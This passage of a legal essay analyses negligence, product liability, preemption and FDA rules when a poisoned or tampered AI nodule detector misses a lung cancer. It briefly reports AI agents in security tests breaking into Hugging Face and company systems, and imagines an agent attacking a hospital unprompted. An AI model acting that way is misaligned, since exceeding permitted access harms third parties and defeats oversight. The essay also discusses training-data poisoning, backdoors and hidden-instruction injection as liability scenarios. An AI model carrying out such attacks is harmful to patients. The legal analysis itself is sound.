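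English law arrived at a similar position through two cases. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field would accept the practice as proper, even if others would not. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that this body of opinion must have a logical basis, which means that its experts must have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. Judges rarely reject expert opinion on this ground, but they might reasonably reject an expert's defence of signing reports based on the tool's output alone, because looking at the scan takes little effort and missing a cancer can cause serious harm.

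The *Bolam* test is harder to apply when the parties dispute what an image shows. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (2000), screeners had passed cervical smears as normal. The trial judge first decided, as a question of fact, what the slides showed, and only then considered whether a competent screener could have passed them. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence. A court could take the same approach to an unaltered CT scan.

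### An intact scan and a silent tool

In variants B and D, and usually in C, the nodule is on the scan, and the radiologist's best defence is that it was reasonable to trust a cleared tool with no known problems.

Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, give this defence some support. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI predicts that an emergency patient has pneumonia and the physician treats for it, but the patient has heart failure. They conclude that the physician may not have been negligent if the tool was lawfully on the market and the physician used it as intended and neither knew nor could have known that the prediction was wrong. They reach the same conclusion for Europe, where most countries also require the patient to prove fault.

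Their conclusion depends on the physician in the example having no way to check the prediction before treating the patient. A radiologist can check a nodule detector by looking at the scan, so it is much harder to argue that the radiologist could not have known the output was wrong. According to Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists, and expect the professional to confirm the result. Stanford HAI reports that in *Sampson v. HeartWise* a court let a claim go to trial on much the same theory. The manufacturer's instructions also matter. If the manufacturer sells the tool as a second reader, a radiologist who uses it to decide which scans to examine is not using it as intended.

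The radiologist very probably had to read the scan, but not necessarily to find the nodule. Competent radiologists miss small nodules, and an expert witness who knows where the cancer later grew will spot it easily. A fairer test would be to give the old scan, mixed in with other scans, to several radiologists who don't know the outcome. If most of them miss the nodule, a radiologist who searched properly and missed it probably met the standard of care, but one who signed the report because the tool flagged nothing probably did not. Both reports would read the same, so logs of how long the scan was open, if the hospital keeps them, might be the only evidence of which one happened.

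Most likely, the radiologist did look at the images, but only after seeing the tool's result and less carefully than usual. The reader experiments suggest that this is enough to mislead even very experienced people. The defence could cite them to argue that a competent radiologist would have made the same error, while the patient could argue that this risk is why a competent radiologist reads the images before seeing the tool's result.

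I don't think a court would currently treat the order of reading as decisive.

 

US courts generally protect a physician whose approach is supported by "a considerable number" of colleagues in good standing (Duffourc and Gerke quote the phrase from an old Pennsylvania case). Many radiologists read images with the AI result already on the screen. Jurors may still care whether a radiologist reads the images before seeing that result. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that workflow influenced how mock jurors saw a radiologist's liability.

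### An altered scan

Even if the radiologist in variant A had read the scan with great care before opening the AI result, they would still have reported it as normal. Selbst (2020) states in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that no theory of negligence assigns liability to someone who could not have prevented the harm by taking more care. The radiologist's reading of the image was therefore not a breach.

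The radiologist might still have breached the duty of care in other ways. If an earlier scan showed the nodule, a competent radiologist would normally compare the two and report that it had gone. That might not have exposed the attack, because some nodules disappear without treatment, but it could have prompted a follow-up scan. The referral might also have mentioned symptoms that a normal scan did not explain, such as coughing up blood. A court would consider whether a competent radiologist would have recommended further tests, as it would in a case without an attacker. Failing to notice visual traces of the tampering is a much weaker basis for a claim, because the radiologists in the experiment by Mirsky and colleagues rarely noticed them. Few people would expect a radiologist to check the file's digital signature by hand, since that is a job for the hospital's systems.

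Variant A also protects a careless radiologist. A radiologist who relied on the tool's output and signed the report without opening the scan has committed a breach, but a proper reading would have produced the same normal report, so the breach did not cause the patient's harm. The same conduct in variant B could lead to a large award.

A patient who has only a clean image to show an expert might ask the court to infer negligence from the accident itself, which US courts sometimes let a jury do under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*. According to Duffourc and Gerke, the patient must show, among other things, that the provider had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury and that such injuries don't usually happen without negligence. The patient probably couldn't show either here, because an intruder controlled the scan for a time and cancers go unreported for many reasons other than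 negligence.

Selbst sees this as a general problem with AI in negligence law. He argues that software brings security flaws into decisions people used to make without it, and that injured people will regularly lose their claims as errors stop being the user's fault. This is fair, but people could tamper with digital images before anyone added AI to the archive. In variant A, the patient would have had the same difficulty if the hospital had never bought the tool.

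### Whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped

Even with a clear breach, the patient has to prove causation in two stages. The first is that a proper reading would probably have found the nodule. *Bolitho* dealt with a similar problem. A doctor failed to attend a two-year-old with breathing difficulties, who then suffered brain damage. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come, but she said she would not have put in a breathing tube, the only thing that would have helped. The court had to decide what she would have done and, if she would have done nothing useful, whether that would have been negligent. The claim failed. A radiologist who skipped the scan could similarly argue that they would have missed the nodule anyway, as would many competent colleagues.

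The attack came before the reading, so it cannot be a superseding cause. Most US courts also limit liability to foreseeable results, but a missed cancer is a foreseeable result of not reading a scan, even if nobody foresaw the poisoned training data. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about autonomous AI agents, makes a related argument against developers who call a harm unforeseeable just because the path to it was new or obscure.

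At the second stage, which is medical, the patient must show that treatment fourteen months earlier would have led to a better result. Some of this may be easy to prove, for instance that a small early cancer needed only surgery and the later one needed chemotherapy as well. It is harder to prove that earlier treatment would have changed whether the patient survived, because some patients die despite early treatment and others survive despite the delay.

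Simons (2023), in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, explains how to calculate the probability that a delayed diagnosis caused a patient's death. Let *B* be the risk of death with a prompt diagnosis and *C* the risk after the delay, so that the delay added *N* = *C* − *B*. If the patient dies, the probability that the delay was the cause is *N*/*C*. Under the traditional rule, the family must show that this probability is more than one half, meaning the delay more than doubled the risk. The family recovers full damages if it shows this and nothing if it does not.

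Most US courts that have considered the question now allow partial damages when the family falls short, under what lawyers call the loss-of-chance doctrine. They usually multiply the full damages by *N*, which Simons calls the subtraction method. He argues that they should multiply by *N*/*C* instead, which he calls the ratio method. With full damages of $1 million, the results for his examples are:

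| Risk of death, prompt diagnosis | Risk of death, after delay | Probability that the delay caused the death | Traditional rule | Subtraction method | Ratio method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 33% | $0 | $150,000 | $333,333 |
| 61% | 75% | 19% | $0 | $140,000 | $187,000 |
| 30% | 70% | 57% | $1,000,000 | Not needed | Not needed |

Simons reasons that the patient has died by the time of the trial, so the chance of surviving the delay is no longer relevant. Courts that subtract usually define the injury as the lost chance itself, not the death. He replies that this view would let people sue over any risk that someone carelessly exposed them to, even if no harm followed. The ratio method does seem to better estimate the harm that the delay caused to patients who have died. However, the nodule patient is still alive, and Simons's argument for the ratio applies only once the feared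 outcome has happened.

Much therefore depends on where the patient sues. In *Smith v. Providence Health & Services*, the Oregon Supreme Court allowed a loss-of-chance claim by a man who had lost a 33% chance of a much better recovery when his stroke went undiagnosed. A significant minority of US courts still apply the traditional rule, as do English courts in cases like this. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in referring a cancer patient had cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, but the House of Lords refused, by three votes to two, to compensate him for the lost chance.

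### Warning signs

A radiologist who has reason to distrust the tool can no longer say that they could not have known. The clearest example is a notice from the manufacturer or the hospital that someone has compromised the tool. A competent radiologist would then read the scans without it. If the notice concerns the image archive, reading without the tool would not help, and the radiologist would need an untouched copy from the scanner or a new scan. A vague notice is harder to act on. Security bulletins about hospital software are common, and a radiology department could not rescan every patient each time one arrived.

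A notice can also arrive after the radiologist has reported the scan. Suppose the hospital learns in the second month that the tool's training data was poisoned and tells its radiologists, but nobody rereads the scans the tool passed as clear. The radiologist may not have been at fault for the original report, but the remaining twelve months of delay would result from a new omission by the hospital, the radiologist or both.

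A physician should certainly question an AI that recommends a dangerous drug in pregnancy. The nodule case gives less warning, because "no finding" is an ordinary result and looks strange only if the radiologist has already seen the nodule. The manipulation would show up over hundreds of patients as a fall in the number of nodules the tool marks, and an individual radiologist might well not see those figures. Poisoning aimed at one demographic group would be even harder to notice. Stanford HAI points out that AI tools already perform differently in different groups, which makes it difficult to prove that a physician should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient.

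### Telling the patient

Physicians must tell patients about a treatment's significant risks before patients agree to it. Whether this duty extends to the use of AI in reading a scan is unsettled. Stanford HAI suggests that policymakers and physicians consider guidelines on this question. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups with 18 surgeons from the US and the EU, who thought patients should know when AI is involved, particularly if following or rejecting its advice could change the outcome.

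Disclosure might be good practice, but a claim based on its absence would probably fail in the nodule case. The patient would have to show that the information would have led to a different decision and that this decision would have avoided the harm. Most people who needed a CT scan would have gone ahead, and in variant A, refusing the AI would not have changed the outcome.

Disclosure after the event matters more, because a patient who hears only that the cancer "was not visible" on the first scan has no reason to suspect manipulation, and the time limit for filing a lawsuit may be running. Many US states extend that limit if a provider has concealed the error, so a provider who stays silent also takes a risk.

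### Once AI is part of usual care

Price and colleagues' advice to use AI only for confirmation works while physicians are free to ignore the AI, but that freedom may not last. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, concluded in July 2026 that professionals in England and Wales may be liable for using AI negligently or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. The statement is not binding and, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes, deals with non-deliberate harm. It is therefore an uncertain guide to sabotage, in which a deliberate attack leads the radiologist to make an accidental mistake.

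If using a nodule detector becomes standard, a radiologist who refuses to use one for fear of manipulation takes a legal risk. Rejecting its advice also becomes riskier. In the table of scenarios, a physician who rejects correct but unusual advice is safe only because the advice is unusual. Iong describes how this pressures physicians to defer to the AI against their own judgement, because they expect a court to judge them by what the AI could do.

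The same change could protect someone who followed a manipulated tool, if enough competent radiologists would also have followed it. But radiologists can use a tool routinely without deferring to it. They could agree that competent practice means running the detector on every scan and also reading every scan themselves, in which case the detector's failure to flag anything would be no defence. That would preserve the human check when the scan is intact, but hospitals would save much less time than they hope to.

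### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that this arrangement is unfair to clinicians. They think clinicians will absorb the liability for AI systems they neither designed nor understand, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. They compare the clinician to the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything, yet the driver would probably be liable in a country with fault-based rules, such as the UK.

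Lawton and colleagues argue that patients have more incentive to sue the doctor than the software company. In England, a patient who sues the company has to identify and prove a defect in an opaque system, under product liability rules that predate modern software. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and vicarious liability means that a solvent employer will pay. The doctor could then seek a contribution from the software company, but would face the same difficulties of proof and perhaps a contract that excludes the claim. Even when the employer pays, the court has found the doctor at fault, and the paper describes the depression and anxiety that can follow. Lawton, a clinician who works on AI, lists being "a potential liability sink" among the paper's competing interests.

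The usual reply is that the professional who signs the report is best placed to catch the error. Selbst objects to letting users escape their duty of care "by buying a fancier computer" and leaving the manufacturer to pay. Many clinicians seem to accept this responsibility. In focus groups described by Medical Economics, surgeons generally thought they remained ultimately responsible, though some wanted to share responsibility when they had followed the AI's instructions properly.

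The reply is persuasive when the clinician can check the output. If the scan is intact, the radiologist has the image, the training and the last opportunity to find the nodule, and should still have a duty to look even if someone else corrupted the tool. But that duty is reasonable only if the hospital allows time for it. If the hospital bought the tool so that each radiologist could report twice as many scans, the radiologist is much closer to the driver with one second to react. The American Medical Association has argued for putting more of the liability on AI developers.

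In variant A, the clinician cannot check the altered scan and negligence law already excuses them, so the fear that they will become a liability sink is mostly misplaced. The patient bears the loss. Clinicians in the United States also lose less often than the metaphor implies. In the studies that Peters reviews, physicians won about half of the jury trials that independent medical experts thought the patient should have won, and 70% to 80% of the close cases. He concludes that if complexity helps anyone, it helps defendants. These figures leave out settlements and don't carry over to England, where judges decide such cases without a jury. Winning also does little to make up for years of litigation.

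Lawton and colleagues would prefer AI that gives clinicians information to weigh instead of a recommendation to accept or reject, and they note that most radiology tools already work roughly this way, by highlighting areas for the radiologist to consider. The radiologist can easily judge a false alarm by looking at the highlighted area. But a tool that has been manipulated to overlook a nodule highlights nothing, so the radiologist has to search the whole scan to find the error.

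## United States product liability and the manufacturer

A patient who sues the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the radiologist was careless. According to Duffourc and Gerke, strict liability requires that the defect that caused the injury existed when the tool left the manufacturer's control. A negligence claim also requires proof that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. The two claims overlap in practice because courts judge designs and warnings largely by what a reasonable manufacturer would have done. However, strict liability applies only to products, and courts have not settled whether software is a product.

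### Whether software is a product

For decades, US courts treated software as a service and resolved disputes over it mainly under the user's contract, according to *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, by the defence lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). One reason was that product liability law usually defines a product as tangible property, and courts disagree about whether data qualifies. Judges also worried about free speech. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass and which earlier decisions had treated as products. It suggested that faulty software might also count as a product.

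The best-known ruling on an AI application is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother claimed that a chatbot's design had caused her son's death. A federal judge in Florida, deciding only whether the suit could continue, held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents this as extending reasoning that courts had already applied to social media. The parties later settled, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. A few months before *Garcia*, a federal judge in California had dismissed a product claim against YouTube and TikTok, partly because, as the law firm Dechert explains, the parents who sued had not clearly identified the product or the defect.

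Litigation in 2026 has produced many new suits but little settled law. In February a California court coordinated a dozen suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). McWaters and Stubblefield read the title as a sign that courts are willing to embrace product claims, but that seems too much to infer from a procedural order. In March a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for harm to a user, but on the basis of negligence. In the autumn OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product at all (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

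A nodule detector should be an easier case than a chatbot. The patient's complaint concerns a missed nodule rather than anyone's ideas or opinions, and radiologists use the tool as an instrument. The FDA also regulates it as a device, although the law firm Crowell & Moring cautioned in *Shifting Liability* (2020) that courts might not follow the FDA's classification in product claims. Courts have already allowed some claims over medical software to proceed. According to Stanford HAI, the court in *Lowe v. Cerner* upheld a claim that a confusing screen in a drug-management program had led physicians to think they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

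If a court refused to call the detector a product, the patient could still sue for negligence. The refusal would matter least in variant C, where the manufacturer may well have been careless about a known flaw, and most in variant B, because even a careful manufacturer can end up with poisoned data.

### Poisoned training data as a manufacturing defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. Duffourc and Gerke suggest that this definition could cover an AI whose training data differs from the data its design called for. Variant B fits that description well, because the manufacturer meant to train the tool on genuine, correctly labelled scans.

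The manufacturer could answer that production went as planned, so any fault lies in the design. Its engineers ran the planned training on the dataset they had chosen, and every copy of the tool is identical, whereas a typical manufacturing defect affects only some units, such as one cracked bottle. This argument has some force, but contamination can affect a whole production run, and a food company couldn't defend itself by showing that the poison had reached every tin. Whether the court treats the fault as a manufacturing defect or a design defect could decide the case, since a patient who has to prove a design defect must usually also show that a better safeguard was available.

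Either way, the missed nodule proves very little by itself. Every detector misses some nodules, and as Duffourc and Gerke point out, an error inherent in a correctly made AI is not evidence of a manufacturing defect. The patient would need to prove that the model was poisoned and that a clean version would have marked this nodule. An expert could try to show the second by removing the corrupted examples, retraining the model and running both versions on the stored scan. The expert would need to know which examples were corrupted and would need the training data, which only the manufacturer or its supplier is likely to have.

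### Whether a safer design was feasible

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This is hard to apply to a neural network because few consumers have any expectations about one. Under the second, a product is defective if its risks outweighed its usefulness, given what a safer design would have cost. Duffourc and Gerke cite a 2010 count by South Carolina's highest court, which found that 35 of the 46 states that recognise strict product liability used some form of this risk-utility test. Most states also require the patient to identify a reasonable alternative design. In the software decisions that Stanford HAI studied, plaintiffs often lost because they could show that the software had failed but not what was wrong with it.

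Variant C avoids much of that difficulty. A published security flaw is a specific defect that an expert can identify, and a patch, if one exists, shows that a safer version was feasible. If the manufacturer never issued a fix, it will have to explain why. If it issued one that the hospital ignored, it can blame the hospital, though the patient might reply that a reasonable design would have installed security updates automatically. That reply is weaker than it would be for a phone, because an untested update can disrupt a radiology department, so hospitals may have good reasons to test updates before installing them.

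In variant A, the tool read the scan correctly, so the patient has to argue that the tool should have checked whether anyone had altered the scan. The digital signatures that Mirsky and colleagues recommended would allow such a check, but only if the scanner had signed the image. In a hospital whose scanners don't sign images, a tool that refused unsigned scans would be useless, and radiologists would soon learn to ignore a warning that appeared on every scan. For now the design claim is probably stronger against the maker of the scanner or the archive, but the claim against the tool's manufacturer will become stronger if signing becomes common.

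Researchers know of no design that makes an image model immune to adversarial inputs. Many states allow a defence if the product matched the state of the art when the manufacturer made it. Some also protect medical products whose benefits justify risks that the best available research could not have removed. A manufacturer that had tested its model against known attacks could make a reasonable case for either defence. Neither would excuse a flaw that a routine patch would have fixed.

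A manufacturer will also cite its compliance with section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which sets security requirements for internet-capable devices, as evidence that its design was reasonable. A patient can cite the same section against a manufacturer that ignored it.

### Warnings to the radiologist and the hospital

Manufacturers must warn of risks they know or should know about, and must keep reviewing research and incident reports after the sale to see whether their warnings are still adequate. For medical devices, the warning normally goes to the physician, who is supposed to weigh the risk and explain it to the patient. Under the learned intermediary rule, which every state has adopted in some form, a manufacturer that properly warns the physician does not have to warn the patient.

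This works better for the side effects of a drug than for a security flaw. A radiologist who learns that the tool needs a patch can't install it, and the people who can may never see the notice. A court might respond as the Washington Supreme Court did in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), which Duffourc and Gerke discuss. The court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it, even though the maker had warned the surgeons. Courts in other states may disagree, but the reasoning fits variant C well, because the hospital is the only party that could have acted on the warning.

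The rule also depends on a doctor exercising judgement. Crowell & Moring warned manufacturers that they might lose this defence if their AI bypassed the doctor, for instance by setting aside normal images without a physician's review. The firm advised them to state in their labelling and marketing that a physician should review every output. Such language can help a developer in court. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, the heart-screening case, the judge dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer partly because its licence left final decisions to the physicians. But a manufacturer must also warn against foreseeable misuse, and if it labels its tool a second reader while advertising how much reading time it saves, it is foreseeable that radiologists will read less.

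A patient who claims that the manufacturer failed to warn must also show that a warning would have made a difference. A general warning that the software may be vulnerable to attack would probably have made none, because hospitals already know this. A notice that named the flaw, the affected version and the patch might have led the hospital to fix the tool before the scan. In variants A and B, the manufacturer may have had nothing that specific to report.

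### The poisoned capsules

In variants A, B and C, the manufacturer can argue that a criminal caused the harm. It would probably cite Judge Goettel's opinion in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988). In February 1986 Diane Elsroth died of cyanide poisoning after taking two Tylenol capsules from a box that appeared untouched. Someone who was never identified had apparently opened the package after it left the factory, poisoned some of the capsules, resealed it and put it on a supermarket shelf. Elsroth's estate sued the supermarket and the manufacturer. It argued that poisonings in Chicago in 1982 had made the danger obvious, and that the manufacturer should have used better packaging or sold the drug only as tablets or caplets, which are harder to tamper with.

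Goettel, a federal trial judge applying New York law, ruled for the defendants without a trial. The packaging had a glued box, a shrink seal and a foil seal, and the FDA had concluded that no package could be tamper-proof. The estate had offered no expert evidence of a better design. Goettel went further on the choice of capsules, holding that drug manufacturers have no duty to design products that "anticipate and frustrate criminal tampering". He compared them to the makers of cheap handguns, whom courts had repeatedly refused to hold liable for shootings.

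A manufacturer in variant C could make many of the same arguments. No software is completely secure, and a manufacturer that followed the FDA's rules can cite its compliance, as the drug company did. One of the company's officials testified that its packaging could not stop "the Rembrandt kind of criminals", and a manufacturer could similarly argue that its security could not stop a state-backed hacking group.

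The analogy is weaker on feasible precautions. The FDA's packaging rule required only that tampering leave visible evidence. A digital signature likewise reveals tampering with a file, so a patient who asks for one isn't asking for an impossible product. Goettel thought the estate was demanding tamper-proof packaging, and said he would have understood its argument if the company had only glued the box shut. Leaving a known flaw open for a year looks more like the glued box than the three seals. A software company can also keep repairing its product after the sale, whereas the drug company couldn't add a seal to a box it had already sold.

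*Elsroth* gives the manufacturer almost no help in variant B, because the poisoned training data is in the tool before anyone sells it. In *Elsroth*, the estate accepted that the cyanide was added after the capsules left the factory, so it made no manufacturing-defect claim against the drug company. Variant A is even further removed from manufacturing than the tampering in *Elsroth*, since the attacker never touched the tool.

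### When a crime does not excuse the manufacturer

Goettel started from the general rule that people need not anticipate crimes by others, with exceptions for those who create a high risk of crime or have a special relationship with the victim. By contrast, section 19 of the third Restatement of Torts, in the volume on physical and emotional harm, says conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's wrongdoing or makes that wrongdoing possible. Section 34 applies the Restatement's risk-based limit on liability when an independent act also causes the harm.

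If the manufacturer in variant C knew of a flaw that let outsiders change the tool's output and did nothing, an attacker's crime in exploiting that flaw doesn't excuse it, because the risk of such an attack is what made its inaction careless. The result could be different if the manufacturer's only fault was testing the tool too little on small nodules, and an attacker then switched off detection altogether. The attack would have caused the miss however well the manufacturer had tested, and hacking is not one of the risks that make poor testing careless.

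This approach helps the patient only after the patient has shown that the manufacturer acted wrongfully. A court that follows *Elsroth* could hold that the manufacturer had no duty to guard against tampering and never reach section 34. Foreseeability therefore matters both to duty and under section 34, and the patient has a good deal of evidence that tampering was foreseeable. In 2015 the FDA urged hospitals to stop using a type of infusion pump that an intruder could control over the network. Mirsky and colleagues published their attack on lung scans in 2019, and in January 2025 the FDA warned that some patient monitors contained a hidden means of remote access.

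A manufacturer could fairly object that a laboratory demonstration shows only that an attack is possible. Duffourc and Gerke note that in product cases a danger counts as foreseeable only if it was reasonable to expect it. By that standard, it is easy to foresee that someone will exploit a known flaw, but much harder to foresee that someone will secretly remove one patient's nodule from a scan, because the public record contains experiments and projections but hardly any confirmed cases. Much would depend on how broadly the court described the risk. If the court described it as the risk that someone would break into hospital software and cause harm, it was plainly foreseeable well before 2026, even if this particular use of the break-in was not.

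Events in 2026 have made intrusion easier to foresee. Techdirt reported in August that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into the AI repository Hugging Face, and that Anthropic had disclosed that its own models breached three companies during security tests. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that by the autumn, senators from both parties wanted to make the developers and users of such models liable for misuse. A manufacturer that left a flaw unpatched after that summer could hardly claim that only a rare expert would have found it.

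If AI agents can find flaws that nobody knew about, a manufacturer that patched every known flaw may argue that no reasonable precaution would have kept the agents out. The patient could answer that manufacturers can use similar AI to search their own code before an attacker does. Neither argument helps much with a tool sold several years ago, because courts generally judge a design by what was feasible when it was sold. Both arguments would matter more in deciding whether the manufacturer kept up with new threats after the sale.

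An AI agent could also attack a hospital without being told to. The manufacturer might then have no wrongdoer to blame, at least under a rule like California's, which requires a crime or an intentional wrong by a third party. Techdirt describes a Ninth Circuit ruling that a person, not the AI tool, gains access under the federal hacking law, and notes that identifying that person can be difficult.

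### Products that are hackable but have hurt nobody

A buyer who learns that a product is easy to hack usually can't recover damages in federal court unless the vulnerability has caused an actual loss. In *Cahen v. Toyota*, car owners alleged that hackers could take control of their vehicles through the onboard computer network, but nobody had hacked their cars. The trial court dismissed the case in 2015 and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2017, because the threat was speculative and the owners had offered no facts to support their claim that the cars were worth less.

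The owners in *Flynn v. FCA* had better evidence of danger, since researchers had taken remote control of a moving Jeep in 2015 and the manufacturer had recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. They claimed that they had overpaid for cars with a security defect. The defendants challenged that claim with evidence, but the owners relied on their allegations and produced no proof of overpayment, so the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2022.

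Neither case blocks a claim by the nodule patient, whose cancer has progressed. They would matter for claims by the many other patients whose scans a poisoned tool had read without harming them, and by a hospital that only regretted buying it. A hospital that had paid radiologists to reread a year of scans would be better placed than the car owners, because it could prove what it had spent. Even so, tort law often leaves purely financial losses to be dealt with under the contract. A manufacturer therefore faces little pressure from damages claims until an attack injures someone.

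### Preemption

Even a well-proved claim fails if federal law displaces it. Winston & Strawn's *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express Preemption* explains that section 360k(a) of the federal device law stops states from imposing requirements on a device that differ from or add to federal ones. A jury verdict that a device needed a safer design counts as a state requirement. Whether it conflicts with a federal requirement depends on how the device came to market.

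In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a state could not use tort law to demand a different design for a balloon catheter that had burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, which examines whether the device itself is safe and effective. After approval, the manufacturer may not make changes that affect safety without the FDA's permission. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker that the FDA had only cleared through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clearance did not require any particular design, so the state claims could proceed. According to figures in the Court's opinions, an average approval took about 1,200 hours of work and a clearance took 20.

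Duffourc and Gerke report that most AI devices have come to market through clearance, because the manufacturer of a new detection tool can usually claim that it is equivalent to an older one. The tool in the nodule case is a cleared device, so the patient's claims should survive under *Lohr*. The manufacturer may still look for a conflict between those claims and the special controls that the FDA sets for some categories of software, since a specific federal requirement can preempt a state claim even without premarket approval. The Supreme Court has not decided how preemption applies to devices that come to market through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

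The patient would have a much harder case if the FDA had approved the tool. According to Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder*, courts will reject challenges to an approved design, and plaintiffs must allege a specific departure from the approval even though the FDA's file is confidential. The approval can also cover accessories. Hudson (2026) discusses a ruling that the instrument used to insert an artificial spinal disc was part of the approved product, so claims about the instrument failed too. By the same reasoning, a detection algorithm approved as part of a scanner might share the scanner's protection.

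Patients can still sue if the device they received departed from what the FDA approved and the departure also broke an ordinary duty under state law. In *DiToto v. Nevro*, a patient alleged that his nerve stimulator delivered more power than the FDA had allowed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2026) dismissed his implied warranty claim and let the other claims against the company continue. According to Jenner Law's *When Can You Sue Maker of Approved Medical Device*, accusing a company of breaking FDA rules is not enough on its own. Poisoned training data might well count as a departure from an approved design, but an unpatched flaw already in the design when the FDA approved it would not.

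### Suppliers of models and data

If the corruption came from a supplier, the patient can still sue the manufacturer for the finished tool, and may be able to sue the supplier too. A component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and did not change substantially when the manufacturer built it into the product. The component maker can avoid liability for a bad design if it followed the manufacturer's specifications and had no reason to see a problem.

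*Garcia* is an early AI case on this point. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judge let the mother sue Google as a component manufacturer, based on allegations that the chatbot's underlying model originated at Google and that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling, and the settlement left the point untested. A firm that sells a manufacturer a pre-trained model and helps adapt it would be in a similar position, unlike one that only uploaded a model for anyone to download. Strict liability covers only those in the business of selling, so it probably doesn't cover academics who share a model for free.

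A supplier of a pre-trained model would argue that the manufacturer changed it substantially by training it further on lung scans. The patient's expert would have to show that the hidden fault survived that training. This is technically plausible, since one of the backdoors Goldwasser and colleagues described can do so. A supplier of scans would argue instead that a dataset is information and not a product. If a court agreed, the patient would have to prove that the supplier had been careless, for example by letting staff add images that nobody checked.

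### A manufacturer that skews its own tool

In variant D, the manufacturer can't blame a criminal third party, because it carried out the scheme itself. The safer alternative design is simply the same tool without the alteration. The skewed output has no medical benefit to weigh against the missed cancers. Even premarket approval would probably not protect the manufacturer, since the FDA would not have approved a secret change made for money.

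The patient could add a claim for fraud and ask for punitive damages, which US courts may award for deliberate wrongdoing on top of compensation. The company that paid for the change didn't make or sell the tool, so the claim against it would be for taking part in the fraud. The scheme would be hard to discover, because a tool tuned to report slightly fewer nodules looks like a cautious product with few false alarms. Without an internal email, a payment record or a whistleblower, the patient would probably sue only the radiologist.

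## FDA cybersecurity requirements for diagnostic software

A patient can't sue a manufacturer simply for breaking the FDA's security rules, because only the government can enforce them. The rules still affect the patient's case because they determine what precautions the manufacturer had to take and what records it should have kept. Acts of Congress and FDA regulations are binding, but FDA guidance only recommends ways to satisfy the law, and a manufacturer may choose another way that works.

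### Which software counts as a device

In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
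- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A nodule detector fails the first condition because it analyzes images. The FDA lists determining the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule as an example of image analysis. A manufacturer can't avoid regulation by showing the radiologist exactly how the tool reached its result, since that would satisfy only the fourth condition.

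The guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. In one change, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA still regulates image analysis. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concluded that the January revision kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) likewise described the new wording on signals as more of a clarification than a change.

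Software that works alongside the detector may not be subject to the FDA's cybersecurity requirements. The FDA's examples include a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation, which benefits from the new policy as long as it doesn't analyse the image itself. An attacker who hid instructions in the text could make such a program leave out a nodule that the radiologist had found, and the FDA would never have reviewed the program's security. The radiologist is supposed to check the draft, but the experiments on automation bias suggest this safeguard is unreliable.

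A separate exclusion covers software that only stores, transfers or displays medical data. The image archive in variant A may therefore not be a device, unless it also processes images, as many archives do. If it isn't a device, its maker has none of the duties described below.

### Section 524B

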